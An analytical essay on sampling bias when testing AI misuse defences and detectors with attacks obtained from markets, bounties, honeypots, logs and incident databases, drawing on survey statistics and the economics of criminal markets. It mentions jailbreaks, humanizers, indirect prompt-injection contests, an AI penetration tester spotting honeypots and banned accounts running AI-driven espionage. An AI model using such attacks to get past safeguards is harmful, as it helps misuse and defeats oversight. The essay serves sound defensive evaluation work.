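# Sampling bias when threat samples come from what adversaries are willing to sell

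## What a threat sample stands for, and how it can mislead

A threat sample is a set of attacks, tools or malicious items used to test a defence. AI developers use such samples to test misuse defences, which stop people from getting harmful help from a model. These include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. Other companies and researchers use threat samples to test AI-content detectors, which are tools for identifying text, images, recordings or video made by AI. The result is usually one percentage. For a filter or a detector, it is the detection rate, or recall, which is the share of attacks that the defence catches. For a model under attack, it is more often the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get past the defence and achieve the attacker's aim. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an attack can get past a filter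 and still fail to achieve that aim.

A company that reports a 95% detection rate wants readers to expect similar results against attacks it did not test, including next month's. Whether that expectation is justified depends on how the tested attacks got into the sample. Testers can only use attacks they can obtain, and the owners of the rest may have good reasons to keep them (economists call it adverse selection when better goods leave a market because buyers cannot judge quality). If the missing attacks are the ones the defence handles worst, the reported rate will be too high, and careful laboratory work will not reveal the error.

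### Where the attacks come from

The most direct way for a researcher to get criminal tools is to buy them from sellers on a forum or messaging channel. These might include a jailbreak, which is an input written to make a model give help it is meant to refuse, or a humanizer, which rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. A sample bought this way contains only what sellers offer to strangers at a posted price, so it misses the tools they use themselves or pass only to old customers.

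Scraping jailbreaks from websites and published papers is cheaper than buying them, and once somebody has made a collection, others reuse it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed people who attack language models to find their faults. Two of them had taken their harmful instructions from the same benchmark, AdvBench, for quite different projects, so several test sets with different names can come from one list. Practitioners who reused a dataset also adopted its categories of harm and often its apparent diversity.

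Developers also pay people to attack their systems, either by hiring red teams or by offering bounties for successful attacks. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its set of biosafety tests. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Somebody who has a more profitable use for the jailbreak, or who doesn't want to give a real name, will not apply. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, expert red-teamers at the British and American government AI institutes, and published papers. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. Most of the 28 came from experienced people attacking safeguards in actual use, which is a real improvement on the academic attacks that earlier studies mainly relied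 on, but the sample still includes only attacks that somebody agreed to hand over.

A honeypot, a decoy account or system that records what attackers do to it, avoids that problem because nobody has to volunteer anything. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, put four decoys online that imitated exposed Ollama servers (Ollama is software for running language models on one's own machines). In 84 days they logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing the models on them, but some visitors tried to break in, mine cryptocurrency or inject prompts. However, the decoys gave scripted replies instead of running a model, and an attacker with a particular victim in mind has no reason to visit a random server. Skilled attackers may also recognise a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which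 an AI penetration tester, a program that hunts for ways into computer systems, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained clues for spotting them, and in 19% when it did not.

A model provider can look in its own logs, which hold real misuse by people who did not know that anyone was studying them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes an account only if Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators flagged it and Anthropic knew enough about its activity to map it onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anyone who misused the model undetected is missing, so the sample cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. Published case studies are narrower still. Anthropic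 states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it chose notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse.

People with no logs and no budget have to rely on incident reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between an incident and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. The losses multiply, so if half of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, one in sixteen would get in. Dramatic, novel, English-language cases with vocal victims are the most likely to be included, while cases connected with terrorism are less likely because governments suppress them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures, likewise warns that the databases depend on media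 coverage, miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large English-speaking companies. Trends can mislead too, since a rising count may mean more attacks or only more people looking for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI brings in more reports, that coverage of each incident may thin out as AI becomes routine, and that companies' own disclosures grow when they spend more on detection.

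### Populations, frames and coverage

Survey statisticians already have terms for how a sample relates to what it stands for. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines the target population as the set of elements about which one wants information. For a defence, that means all the attacks the measurement is meant to apply to, such as every attempt next year to get weapons advice from a certain model, or every AI-written essay that students hand in at a certain university. Lohr's *Coverage and Sampling* defines the sampling frame as a list, map or other specification of the units from which one may select a sample, such as a telephone directory. For attacks, the frame may be a forum, a merchant's stock or a prompt website. Lohr defines coverage as the percentage of the population of interest that the frame includes, which for attacks is the share of the target population that had any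 chance of entering the sample.

Lu (2024), in *Stat472/572 Sampling*, course notes on Lohr's textbook *Sampling: Design and Analysis*, uses a telephone poll of likely voters to show how the sampling frame and the population can differ. Some voters have no telephone, some people with telephones cannot vote, and others do not pick up or refuse to answer. Similar problems arise when sampling from a criminal forum, where some attacks are never offered for sale, some items on sale are not working attacks, and some sellers will not deal with a stranger. Lu also lists samples made up entirely of volunteers, such as call-in polls, among the causes of bias, and a bounty programme produces a sample of this kind.

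Selection bias arises when an attack's chance of entering the sample is related to how well the defence handles it. Low coverage alone does not cause this bias, since a frame that missed half of all attacks purely by chance would still give the right detection rate on average. Statistics Canada notes that when the population a survey can reach differs from the target population, even a perfectly random sample supports conclusions only about the part it can reach. A test can therefore support the claim that a filter caught 95% of the jailbreaks on one website in March without supporting the claim that it catches 95% of all jailbreaks.

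Attacks are also harder to sample than voters, because a government can count voters, while the population of attacks depends partly on what the tester chooses to ask. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of some population quantity, and that testers should state which one. In their framework, the tester writes down what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each harmful goal, and what resources and information attackers have. They found that jailbreak studies often skip this step and report rates based on a vague idea of safety.

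### Three questions behind one percentage

Even a tester with a complete list of attacks would have to choose how to count them. The same defence has different detection rates depending on whether the tester measures the share of attempts it catches, the share of distinct methods it catches, or how much harm it prevents. A phishing script that runs a million times counts as a million attempts but only one method. A jailbreak that one person uses once, for something terrible, hardly shows up in either count.

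The busiest attackers dominate any count of attempts. In the decoy study by Elzer and colleagues, the median address sent two or three requests, while one address sent 63,690, more than a fifth of all the requests recorded. A defence that blocked only that address would have scored above 20% on requests blocked.

An attack's success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people hid malicious instructions in emails, files and web pages that AI agents would read. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks. In a chat, a contestant tried something and watched the response. A submission was an attack that the contestant sent in for judging after seeing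 the response. The success rate was 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission. Neither figure measures how common successful attacks are in the world. A few skilled contestants produced a disproportionate share of the results, and contestants saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. That seems fair given how much contestants could see, but it is less clear that a $40,000 prize pool drew people as skilled and patient as any real attacker.

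The gap between the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals that attackers reach can be wider still. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. A little over 62,000 attempts (3.4%) worked, yet contestants broke every model repeatedly on every behaviour that the organisers had chosen as a target. A developer could truthfully report that about 97% of attempts failed, even though attackers reached all of their goals.

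If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a request that gets a harmful answer once in a hundred times has a 98% chance of getting at least one over 392 tries. An attacker who can keep trying cares about this cumulative chance, while a defender who bans accounts after a few failures may reasonably care about the single-try rate.

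Harm is the hardest to count. The three ways of counting can be compared in the Anthropic dataset, which contains 832 accounts, 13,873 observed actions and 482 distinct techniques. Lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network, made up 0.7% of the actions, so a filter that missed every instance would lose less than one percentage point on a count of actions. But the 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a marker of a dangerous actor. Counting techniques would not have picked out the group with the maximum score of 100 either. It ran an espionage campaign largely through an AI agent and used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Guru and colleagues built these composite scores partly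 from Anthropic's own classifiers, so the scores are informed judgments about danger and do not measure damage. Anyone who weights attacks by harm will have to rely on similar judgments.

### How the mix of attacks moves the score

The effect of a lopsided sample is simple to write down. Divide the attacks into strata, groups of attacks that the tester samples and reports separately, and number them k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let rₖ be the detection rate in stratum k. Let wₖ be that stratum's share of the target population, by attempts, methods or harm, whichever the tester has chosen. Let vₖ be its share of the threat sample. Both sets of shares add up to 1. Then:

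True rate = Σ wₖ rₖ

Measured rate = Σ vₖ rₖ

Bias = measured rate − true rate = Σ (vₖ − wₖ) rₖ

This assumes that, within each stratum, the sampled attacks are about as easy to catch as the unsampled ones. If they are not, the difference adds a second error.

The bias vanishes if the sample has the same mix as the population, because then every vₖ − wₖ is zero. It also vanishes if the defence does equally well in every stratum, because the differences in shares sum to zero and still do when all are multiplied by the same rate. Otherwise, the errors cancel only by chance. The measured rate is too high when the sample has too many attacks the defence catches easily, and too low when it has too many hard ones.

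Detection rates differ between groups of attacks, sometimes enormously. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware, more than 42 antivirus engines flagged even the hardest samples from the Cookiethief family, while the Gigabud family included samples that no engine flagged. An antivirus product could get almost any score on a mix of these two families, depending on how many samples of each the tester included.

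The table uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. Suppose attacks come in three strata: bought attacks, which anyone can get off the shelf; customised attacks, which somebody has adapted for a particular job; and private attacks, which their owners never sell. Defence A is excellent against bought attacks and poor against private ones. Defence B performs more evenly across the three.

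| | Bought | Customised | Private | Overall rate, A | Overall rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of A | 95% | 70% | 20% | | |
| Detection rate of B | 90% | 80% | 60% | | |
| Shares in a market sample | 99% | 1% | 0% | 94.75% | 89.9% |
| Shares of all attempts | 90% | 9% | 1% | 92.0% | 88.8% |
| Shares of all harm | 30% | 30% | 40% | 57.5% | 75.0% |

The market sample overstates A's score by 2.75 percentage points for attempts, which most buyers could accept, but by 37.25 points for harm. It also overstates B's score, by 1.1 points for attempts and 14.9 for harm. A leads in the market sample and in a count of attempts, but B leads by 17.5 points when attempts are weighted by harm.

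Nobody knows the real shares of harm to the nearest ten points, but a buyer can choose between the two defences without that precision. A beats B by 5 points on bought attacks and loses by 10 on customised and 40 on private ones. B is therefore the better choice whenever three times the customised share of harm plus nine times the private share exceeds 100%. If there were no customised attacks, private attacks would need to do only a little over 11% of the harm. A buyer should choose B whether they think private attacks do a quarter of the harm or half of it.

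The same arithmetic applies to progress over time. Suppose A's developers train it on more bought attacks and raise its rate on them from 95% to 99%. Its score on the market sample rises by almost 4 points, while the share of harm it prevents rises by 1.2 points.

*Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) proposes using the weighted sum as a correction, by measuring detection separately in each category of file and then weighting the categories to match a desired distribution. Anti-malware vendors can specify the mix they think proper for evaluating their own product, though the paper concedes that it is not really possible to know the realistic mix for a given user. Fraud researchers reweight cases by their chance of selection (inverse-probability weighting), but reweighting cannot recover an attack that had no chance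 of entering the sample. In the example, the market sample contains no private attacks, so a tester cannot learn from it that A catches 20% of them.

Practitioners tend to expect sampling bias to make a defence look better than it is. Naked Security's *Garbage in, garbage out* (2017) reports a talk by Hillary Sanders, a data scientist at the security company Sophos, who said that the accuracy researchers claim for security models is always wrong and almost always too optimistic. She argued that nobody can estimate a model's real accuracy without data resembling what it will meet in use. As a second-best remedy, she suggested testing the model on datasets from several unrelated sources and seeing how much the results vary. This gives a rough idea of how much a score depends on the test data, but it doesn't account for attacks missing from all of the sources.

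### The part that nobody sampled

Where part of the population is out of reach, one can still say something definite. Let c be the coverage of the frame and r the detection rate inside it, with attacks weighted as they are in the target population. Let u be the unknown detection rate outside it. The true rate is then cr + (1 − c)u. Nothing in the sample bears on u, but as a rate it must lie between 0 and 1, and so:

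cr ≤ true rate ≤ cr + 1 − c

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the same bound for surveys with missing answers. Manski studies partial identification, which concerns what can be inferred from data that don't determine a single number. The bound's width is 1 − c, the share of the population that nobody observed.

If testers comparing the two defences can sample bought and customised attacks properly but never see a private one, their coverage is 99% when measured by attempts. A must then catch between 91.8% and 92.8% of attempts, and B between 88.2% and 89.2%. These intervals do not overlap, so A catches more attempts, whatever the private attacks are like. Measured by harm, coverage drops to 60%. A could prevent between 49.5% and 89.5% of harm, and B between 51% and 91%. These intervals overlap so much that testers cannot tell which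 defence prevents more harm.

Buying more attacks from the same merchants does not narrow the bound, because its width does not depend on sample size. A larger sample from the frame gives a more precise estimate of r but does not change u, since every new purchase comes from the part that the tester could already see.

A large sample can even make matters worse, by making people more confident in the wrong number. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of a sample average in 2018, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) writes it out:

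Error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. ρ is the data defect correlation, the correlation between whether an item gets into the sample and its outcome. When testing a defence, the outcome is whether the defence catches the attack. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. In an invented example, a defence catches 90% of a million attacks, and a tester uses a sample of 100,000 with a ρ of only 0.05. The square root is 3 and σ is 0.3, so the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.3, or 4.5 percentage points, and the tester reports 94.5%. The usual formula for a random sample of that size would give a standard error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

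Meng also converted such an error into an effective sample size, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains as the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate. For the 100,000 attacks it is about 44. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 American presidential election, shows that if the correlation ρ and the sampled fraction stay the same as such a sample grows, the distance between the estimate and the truth, measured in standard errors, increases with the square root of n. Bigger polls are then more likely to have confidence intervals that miss the truth. Nobody can detect this from the sampled items alone, because they aren't enough to estimate ρ.

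Coverage, c, is harder to determine for threat samples than for surveys, because a pollster knows how many people did not answer, while a buyer of jailbreaks does not know how many exist. The buyer has to estimate coverage from outside evidence or guess it. The cautious course is to use the lowest believable figure, since the range of possible true detection rates widens at both ends as coverage falls. With a detection rate of 95% inside the frame, coverage of 90% puts the true rate between 85.5% and 95.5%. If coverage might be as low as 60%, the range is 57% to 97%.

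Manski argues that a wide interval is an accurate report of ignorance, and that anyone who wants a narrower one should add assumptions openly and defend them. The usual assumption is that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. It yields a single number, but he finds it rarely credible when the data come from passive observation. Many people will still find an interval of 40 points useless, and the complaint is old. Manski recounts that William Cochran, with Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, suggested a similar worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

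An intermediate assumption, that the unseen attacks are no easier to catch than the seen ones, suits attacks fairly well. Under it, u is at most r, so the upper end of the bound falls from cr + 1 − c to r. For harm, that puts A between 49.5% and 82.5% and B between 51% and 85%. The ranking is still open, but each headline rate is now an upper limit. How far one can trust that limit depends on whether owners keep their better attacks back.

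### Attacks that do not work

Many items in the sample may not work, though the discussion so far has treated them all as real attacks. Merchants sell fakes, model updates break old jailbreaks, and an attack that works on one model may fail on another. The organisers of the prompt-injection contest released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, but did not transfer to any closed model. A sample made up of those 95 would contain no working attacks for testing a closed model.

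Suppose a share d of the sample is duds, the test records duds as caught at a rate q, and the defence catches working attacks at a rate r. The measured rate is (1 − d)r + dq, which differs from the true rate r by d(q − r), so it is too high if q is greater than r and too low if q is less than r.

If 30% of the items in a sample are duds and a filter catches 80% of working attacks, the measured catch rate depends on how the tester counts the duds. If every attempt that produced no harmful output counts as a success for the defence, all the duds count as caught and the measured rate is 86%. If the tester counts only what the filter flags, and the filter lets nine in ten duds through because they contain nothing dangerous, the measured rate for the same filter is 59%.

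Harmless requests labeled as harmful also lower the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, all meant to request something that AI companies' policies forbid. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly permissible. If a model answers those two, the test records two successful attacks, even though both answers are allowed. Graders add further error when they misjudge the model's answers.

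Testers can remove duds, but they have to identify them without using the defence being tested. For a jailbreak, they can give the altered prompt to a similar model without refusal training. If the disguise has garbled the request so badly that even this model cannot give a useful answer, the jailbreak is a dud. Discarding every attack that fails against the defended model would be simpler, but it would ruin the measurement by also removing the attacks that the defence stopped.

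## Why the strongest attacks are seldom for sale

A detection rate measured on bought attacks is an upper limit only if owners tend to keep their better attacks back. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, gave an economic argument that they do. The low price of stolen credit cards puzzled them. On public channels of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early online chat system, sellers asked between 50 cents and $12 for a card number, even when the account held several thousand dollars. Nobody who could get at the money would sell for that, and a seller who couldn't should have been able to find someone who would do it for less than 99% of the proceeds.

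Their explanation runs as follows:

1. A seller knows what the goods are worth, and a buyer can't find out before paying.
2. An honest seller has no convincing way to prove quality, and nobody punishes a dishonest one.
3. Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects the average of what is on sale.
4. Owners of better goods would get less than the goods are worth to them, so they stay away.
5. Owners with trusted partners deal with them instead, which leaves the open market to people who have no better option.

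The IRC channels fitted the first two premises well. A seller could sell the same card number to ten people, who would then compete for the balance. Some phishing kits (ready-made fake websites for stealing passwords) contained hidden code that sent the stolen data back to the kit's author. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a simple checksum, so they were not valid card numbers. One seller offered as proof a screenshot of a bank account holding $21,431.18, which anyone could have altered. A seller denounced as a cheat could start again under a new nickname.

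### When buyers cannot judge quality

The third and fourth premises come from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Herley and Florêncio give a simple version of his model. Quality q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An owner will sell for any price above q, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 3q/2. Every item is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every item should be sold.

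Suppose that buyers can't see q, and that the price is p. Owners offer only goods with q up to p, because anything better is worth more to them than the price. The mean quality of the goods on offer is therefore p/2. Buyers will pay one and a half times that, or 3p/4, which is less than p. If the price drops to 3p/4, the best quarter of the goods on offer disappears, and buyers will then pay only 9p/16. The same thing happens at every price above zero, so nothing is sold, even though every item is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

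Unlike these buyers, a researcher collecting a threat sample doesn't have to make a profit and can pay p for whatever turns up. But the sample then contains only goods with q between 0 and p. From a thousand purchases at a price of 0.4, the researcher learns a lot about the range from 0 to 0.4 and nothing about goods above it. In this model, the best goods appear only when the researcher pays 1 for every item, which is twice what the average item is worth to its owner.

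Suppose that a defence catches an attack of quality q with probability 1 − q. It catches half of all attacks, but 1 − p/2 of those bought at price p. When p is 0.4, that share is 80%, so the measured detection rate is 30 percentage points too high. Coverage in this example is 40%, and the worst-case bound from the previous section puts the true rate between 32% and 92%. That range contains the true rate of 50% but is too wide to be much use.

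The factor of 3/2 is one of two questionable parts of this model. If a buyer would pay k times what an item is worth to its owner, buyers facing an unknown item will offer kp/2, which is more than p whenever k is greater than 2. The market then survives and even the best goods are sold. This is quite possible when the owner has no use for the attack, as with a security researcher who finds a flaw in a phone but does not want to break into one.

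A market can also survive without its best goods, so active trading doesn't prove that good attacks are on sale. If quality runs from 0.2 to 1 and the factor is again 3/2, the price settles at 0.6. Goods below that quality are sold, and sellers keep the better half.

The other suspect assumption is that valuable attacks are hard to catch. Stolen card numbers are cheap because they are hard to turn into cash, which has little to do with whether a filter would spot them. An attack can get past every defence and still earn its owner nothing. The assumption is more reasonable for a tool designed solely to get past a defence, such as a humanizer, because its customers are paying for evasion.

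### What cheats cost everyone else

Herley and Florêncio call sellers who take the money and deliver nothing "rippers", and treat them as a tax on every trade. They estimate the tax from card prices. A survey of fraud victims had put the typical loss on a stolen card at $350. If banks stop 90% of the fraud, a working card is worth about $35 to a criminal. Take $3.50 as the asking price, and suppose that buyers want to double their money to make the risk worthwhile. If cheats sell a share f of the cards, then:

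35(1 − f) − 3.50 = 3.50

This gives f = 0.8, so four cards in five come from cheats. Out of 1,000 cards sold, the honest sellers receive $700 for 200 working cards and the cheats receive $2,800 for 800 worthless ones. The buyers pay $3,500 and commit $7,000 worth of fraud, for the $3,500 profit they wanted.

Honest sellers do worst in this market. A buyer who trusted the seller and wanted to double their money would pay $17.50 for a working card, five times the market price. A seller who can find such a buyer has a strong reason never to sell to strangers.

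The 80% figure depends heavily on the inputs. If banks stopped 95% of the fraud, the result would be 60%, and if they stopped 80%, it would be 90%. Herley and Florêncio also had no completed sales to check it against, because none of the studies they drew on had observed one. The calculation shows how a card could sell for a tenth of its value, but it should not be read as a measurement.

When trading with strangers is this expensive, people form lasting groups. The economist Ronald Coase explained ordinary firms this way in 1937, and Herley and Florêncio apply his idea to crime. They describe a two-tier economy. In the upper tier, gangs and alliances deal with partners they already know and extract the full value of what they steal. Criminals in the lower tier trade on open channels and pay the tax. As evidence for the upper tier, Herley and Florêncio cite the Rockphish gang, which other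 researchers credited with about half of all phishing attacks, and the operators of the Storm botnet (a network of hijacked computers), who seem to have sent spam on their own behalf instead of renting the network out.

The people who still sell on open channels are newcomers, cheats, people looking for long-term partners, and people with goods they can't use themselves. Herley and Florêncio conclude that the goods there are "easy to acquire, but hard to monetize". They believe the upper tier's activities are largely invisible and probably account for most of the losses. Their argument is hard to test because, if it is right, evidence about the upper tier will be scarce.

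They also think the lower tier, because it is much larger, causes most of the indirect costs, such as filtering spam and answering customers' calls. Attacks bought on the open market may therefore give a fairly good measure of the share of attempts a defence stops, but not of the share of losses it prevents.

### Reasons to withhold that have nothing to do with cheating

The lemons argument is weaker when buyers can check quality before they pay, as they partly can with attacks on AI systems. A buyer can choose a request and ask to see the model's jailbroken answer, or run a humanizer's output through a detector. Neither test shows whether the seller has already sold the same attack to many others, or whether it will still work next week. But even when buyers can verify quality, an owner may have good reasons not to sell.

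An attack loses value when others have it. Software costs nothing to copy, and each additional attacker who uses it gives the defender another chance to notice the attack and fix the weakness. With a jailbreak, the developer may be able to fix the weakness for all of the model's users at once. Even advertising can lose the seller sales. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a seller who explains how an exploit works may reveal enough for a reader to reproduce it without paying.

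A well-organised group may also earn more by using the attack than by selling it. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) applies transaction cost economics, the theory of when a business makes something itself and when it buys, to this choice. Standard parts, which any customer can use and many suppliers can provide, suit an anonymous market. A group is more likely to make a complex, highly customised part itself, or to get it under a special contract. A group that already has the rest of the operation, including a way to launder the proceeds, has no need to share the profit with a buyer.

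Selling also exposes the seller, because advertising, answering questions and taking payment all leave records. Campobasso and colleagues describe an account called Grandhost that advertised hosting for criminals on three forums from 2010. A US indictment in October 2017 identified the man alleged to be behind it. A gang that uses its own attack also takes risks, but it doesn't have to spend years advertising publicly.

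Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, combines these considerations for software flaws. A flaw is worth the expected payoff from turning it into lasting access for a particular buyer, minus the costs of discovery, of combining it with other flaws, of upkeep, of exposure and of decay over time. The owner's decision to sell can be written more simply. Let P be the price on offer, D the earnings the owner will lose once others have the attack, and E the expected cost of exposure. The owner gains by selling only if:

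P > D + E

D is close to zero for an owner who can't use the attack, so they will accept almost any price. A working gang's D may be most of what the attack would ever earn. Informed buyers will also pay more for a better attack, so the inequality alone doesn't guarantee that the best attacks stay private. They stay private when D rises faster with quality than P does, which seems likely when the buyers are strangers with less skill than the owner, and less likely when the buyer is a government.

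### Three kinds of absence: the case of zero-days

An attack may be missing from a researcher's sample because its owner won't sell it to anyone, won't sell it to researchers, or charges more than the researcher can spend. Zero-day exploits are a good source of examples of all three. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and it is a zero-day until someone releases a fix.

Private stockpiles are hard to study, but Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the American research organisation RAND, got rare access to data on one for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The data covered more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of which were still unknown to the public. The exploits and the flaws behind them had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery, though about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine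 and a half years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year. Once a researcher had found a usable flaw, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

A tester relying on public disclosures would therefore have missed more than half of this collection. The data show that much of what the owners had stayed undisclosed for years, but not that they would have refused every offer. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection is small and perhaps unusual, and that the study counts public disclosures, while the policy debate is mostly about rival intelligence agencies finding the same flaw in secret. For sampling, public disclosure is close to the right measure, because testers don't get the flaws that rivals find in secret either.

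In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, platform, type of source code and class of exploit, and found no characteristic that distinguished long-lived flaws from short-lived ones. If hidden exploits resemble public ones, a public sample is less misleading than its low coverage suggests. But the analysis used only 127 exploits, too few to rule out moderate differences, and none of these characteristics measures how well an exploit gets past a particular defence.

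Other zero-days are for sale, but only to certain buyers. Brokers buy them from the people who find them, then resell them. According to 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, the brokers Crowdfense and Zerodium say their customers are usually government agencies and contractors. The trade used to be even more secretive. When Zerodium published its first price list, Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* quoted the broker's chief executive as saying that the first rule of the business was never to discuss prices in public. Even a university laboratory with enough money would have to persuade a broker to accept it as a customer.

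Criminal sellers have their own ways of choosing buyers. Campobasso and colleagues describe a seller who, in July 2022, offered what he said was the stolen source code of a government spyware product for Android phones and iPhones, for an eight-digit dollar price. Other members of the forum doubted the offer, and one long-standing member thought the seller should first deposit $500,000 or $1 million. A second forum banned the seller after he and a potential buyer couldn't agree on how to handle the payment. It is unclear whether the code was genuine, and an evaluator could hardly have joined the negotiations to find out.

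Price is another obstacle. The news site ForkLog reports that Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for an attack that takes over an iPhone without a trace and without the owner tapping anything, and up to $5 million for the Android equivalent. Zerodium's top payout of about $2.5 million once led the market but no longer looks attractive. These are only offers, and may not have been accepted. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks published prices by the strength of the evidence. It doesn't count brokers' price lists or asking prices on forums as confirmed sales, which excludes the $20 million publicly offered by the broker Operation Zero. It does count the $900,000 paid to the security company Azimuth for getting into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, because named sources told journalists about the payment. Real prices may be well below the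 advertised ones and still exceed the budgets of most people who test defences.

Exploits on open markets cost almost nothing by comparison. Van Wegberg and colleagues studied eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017 and found 115 listings for exploits. The median price was $5.26 and the highest was $500. At the mean price of $28.64, a researcher could have bought all 115 for about $3,300. Most were ordinary, such as malicious macros for Microsoft Office. Van Wegberg and colleagues expected rare exploits for iPhones or the Chrome browser to be sold through specialised markets or private deals.

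More money helps only when price is the obstacle. To buy from sellers who vet their customers, a researcher also needs their trust, or a partner they trust, such as a government agency. Attacks that nobody will sell have to come from other sources, such as investigations of actual break-ins or testers who build attacks themselves. Building attacks is getting easier. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the security company XBOW took six days to build an exploit that combined three flaws in Chrome and could run code on Windows. Google has fixed all three. Testers can use an attack built this way to show that a defence has a weakness, but not to find out how many criminals already know about it.

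### Markets that work

The main objection to the lemons argument is that criminals have since learned to run markets. In *Then and Now*, Allodi, Corradin and Massacci compared a market that failed with one that worked. The one that failed was Carders.de, a German forum for stolen cards. Hackers leaked its database in 2010. Its rules were mostly unenforced. New users were supposed to post five messages before they could trade, but more than half of the people in the lowest trading section got in sooner. Banned users had higher reputation scores on average than users in good standing. Known cheats received as many trade enquiries as everybody else, as one would expect if buyers couldn't identify them.

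Even Carders.de had some trade. In a random sample of 50 private conversations, 43 were about a deal and 27 reached one. So people may still use a market that is full of cheats and has no working rules.

The market that worked was a Russian-language forum for exploits and malware. Allodi and colleagues, who call it HackMarket.ru to hide its identity, were undercover there from 2011 to 2014. Newcomers had to show the administrators that they owned accounts on other criminal forums. Only users with more than 30 posts could rate others, and nobody could change another user's score by more than five points a day. Reputation generally rose with a user's rank, as it should.

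A buyer who felt cheated could also bring a case, with chat logs and payment records as evidence. A seller who ignored the case for seven days lost automatically. One dispute over $2,800 took 29 days and ended with the seller's ban. In another, over $1,400, the administrator found the seller not guilty. The forum published lists of cheats, and getting back in after a ban was hard.

This is good evidence against the second premise, at least for forums of this kind. Where cheating is punished, honest sellers can do business, and Allodi and colleagues cite several studies showing that the attack tools traded on such markets work. But the three trials they describe all concerned buyers who had paid and received nothing. Punishing non-delivery gives a gang no reason to sell its best attack, because the gang would still lose as much from copying and exposure. Background checks that keep out cheats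 also keep out many researchers. Allodi and colleagues got in, but didn't download the whole forum for fear of being detected.

Campobasso and colleagues tested a wider range of markets. They searched 23 forums for 836 aliases used by 480 people whom the authorities had charged with cybercrime between 2011 and 2021. They counted a clear hit when an account had the same name as the alias and had advertised the same kind of goods or services that led to the alias owner's arrest. They found 32 clear hits for 25 aliases, on nine of the forums. About 60% of the hits were on three forums.

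On average, the nine forums with clear hits were older than the other fourteen and had fewer posts. They more often screened their members or charged for admission. The clearest difference was that their administrators were more likely to stay out of the trade they were supposed to referee. Because they compared so many features across only 23 forums, Campobasso and colleagues use their statistical tests only to guide discussion.

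The result supports Allodi and colleagues, since people who sold effective criminal services did choose forums, and chose the better-run ones. It also means that a researcher who picks a forum for its size or fame may pick the wrong one. However, everybody in the dataset had been caught, and the search was for people who sold, so gangs that never advertised could not produce a clear hit. A forum without a clear hit may also have had competent sellers whom the police hadn't found, as Campobasso and colleagues acknowledge.

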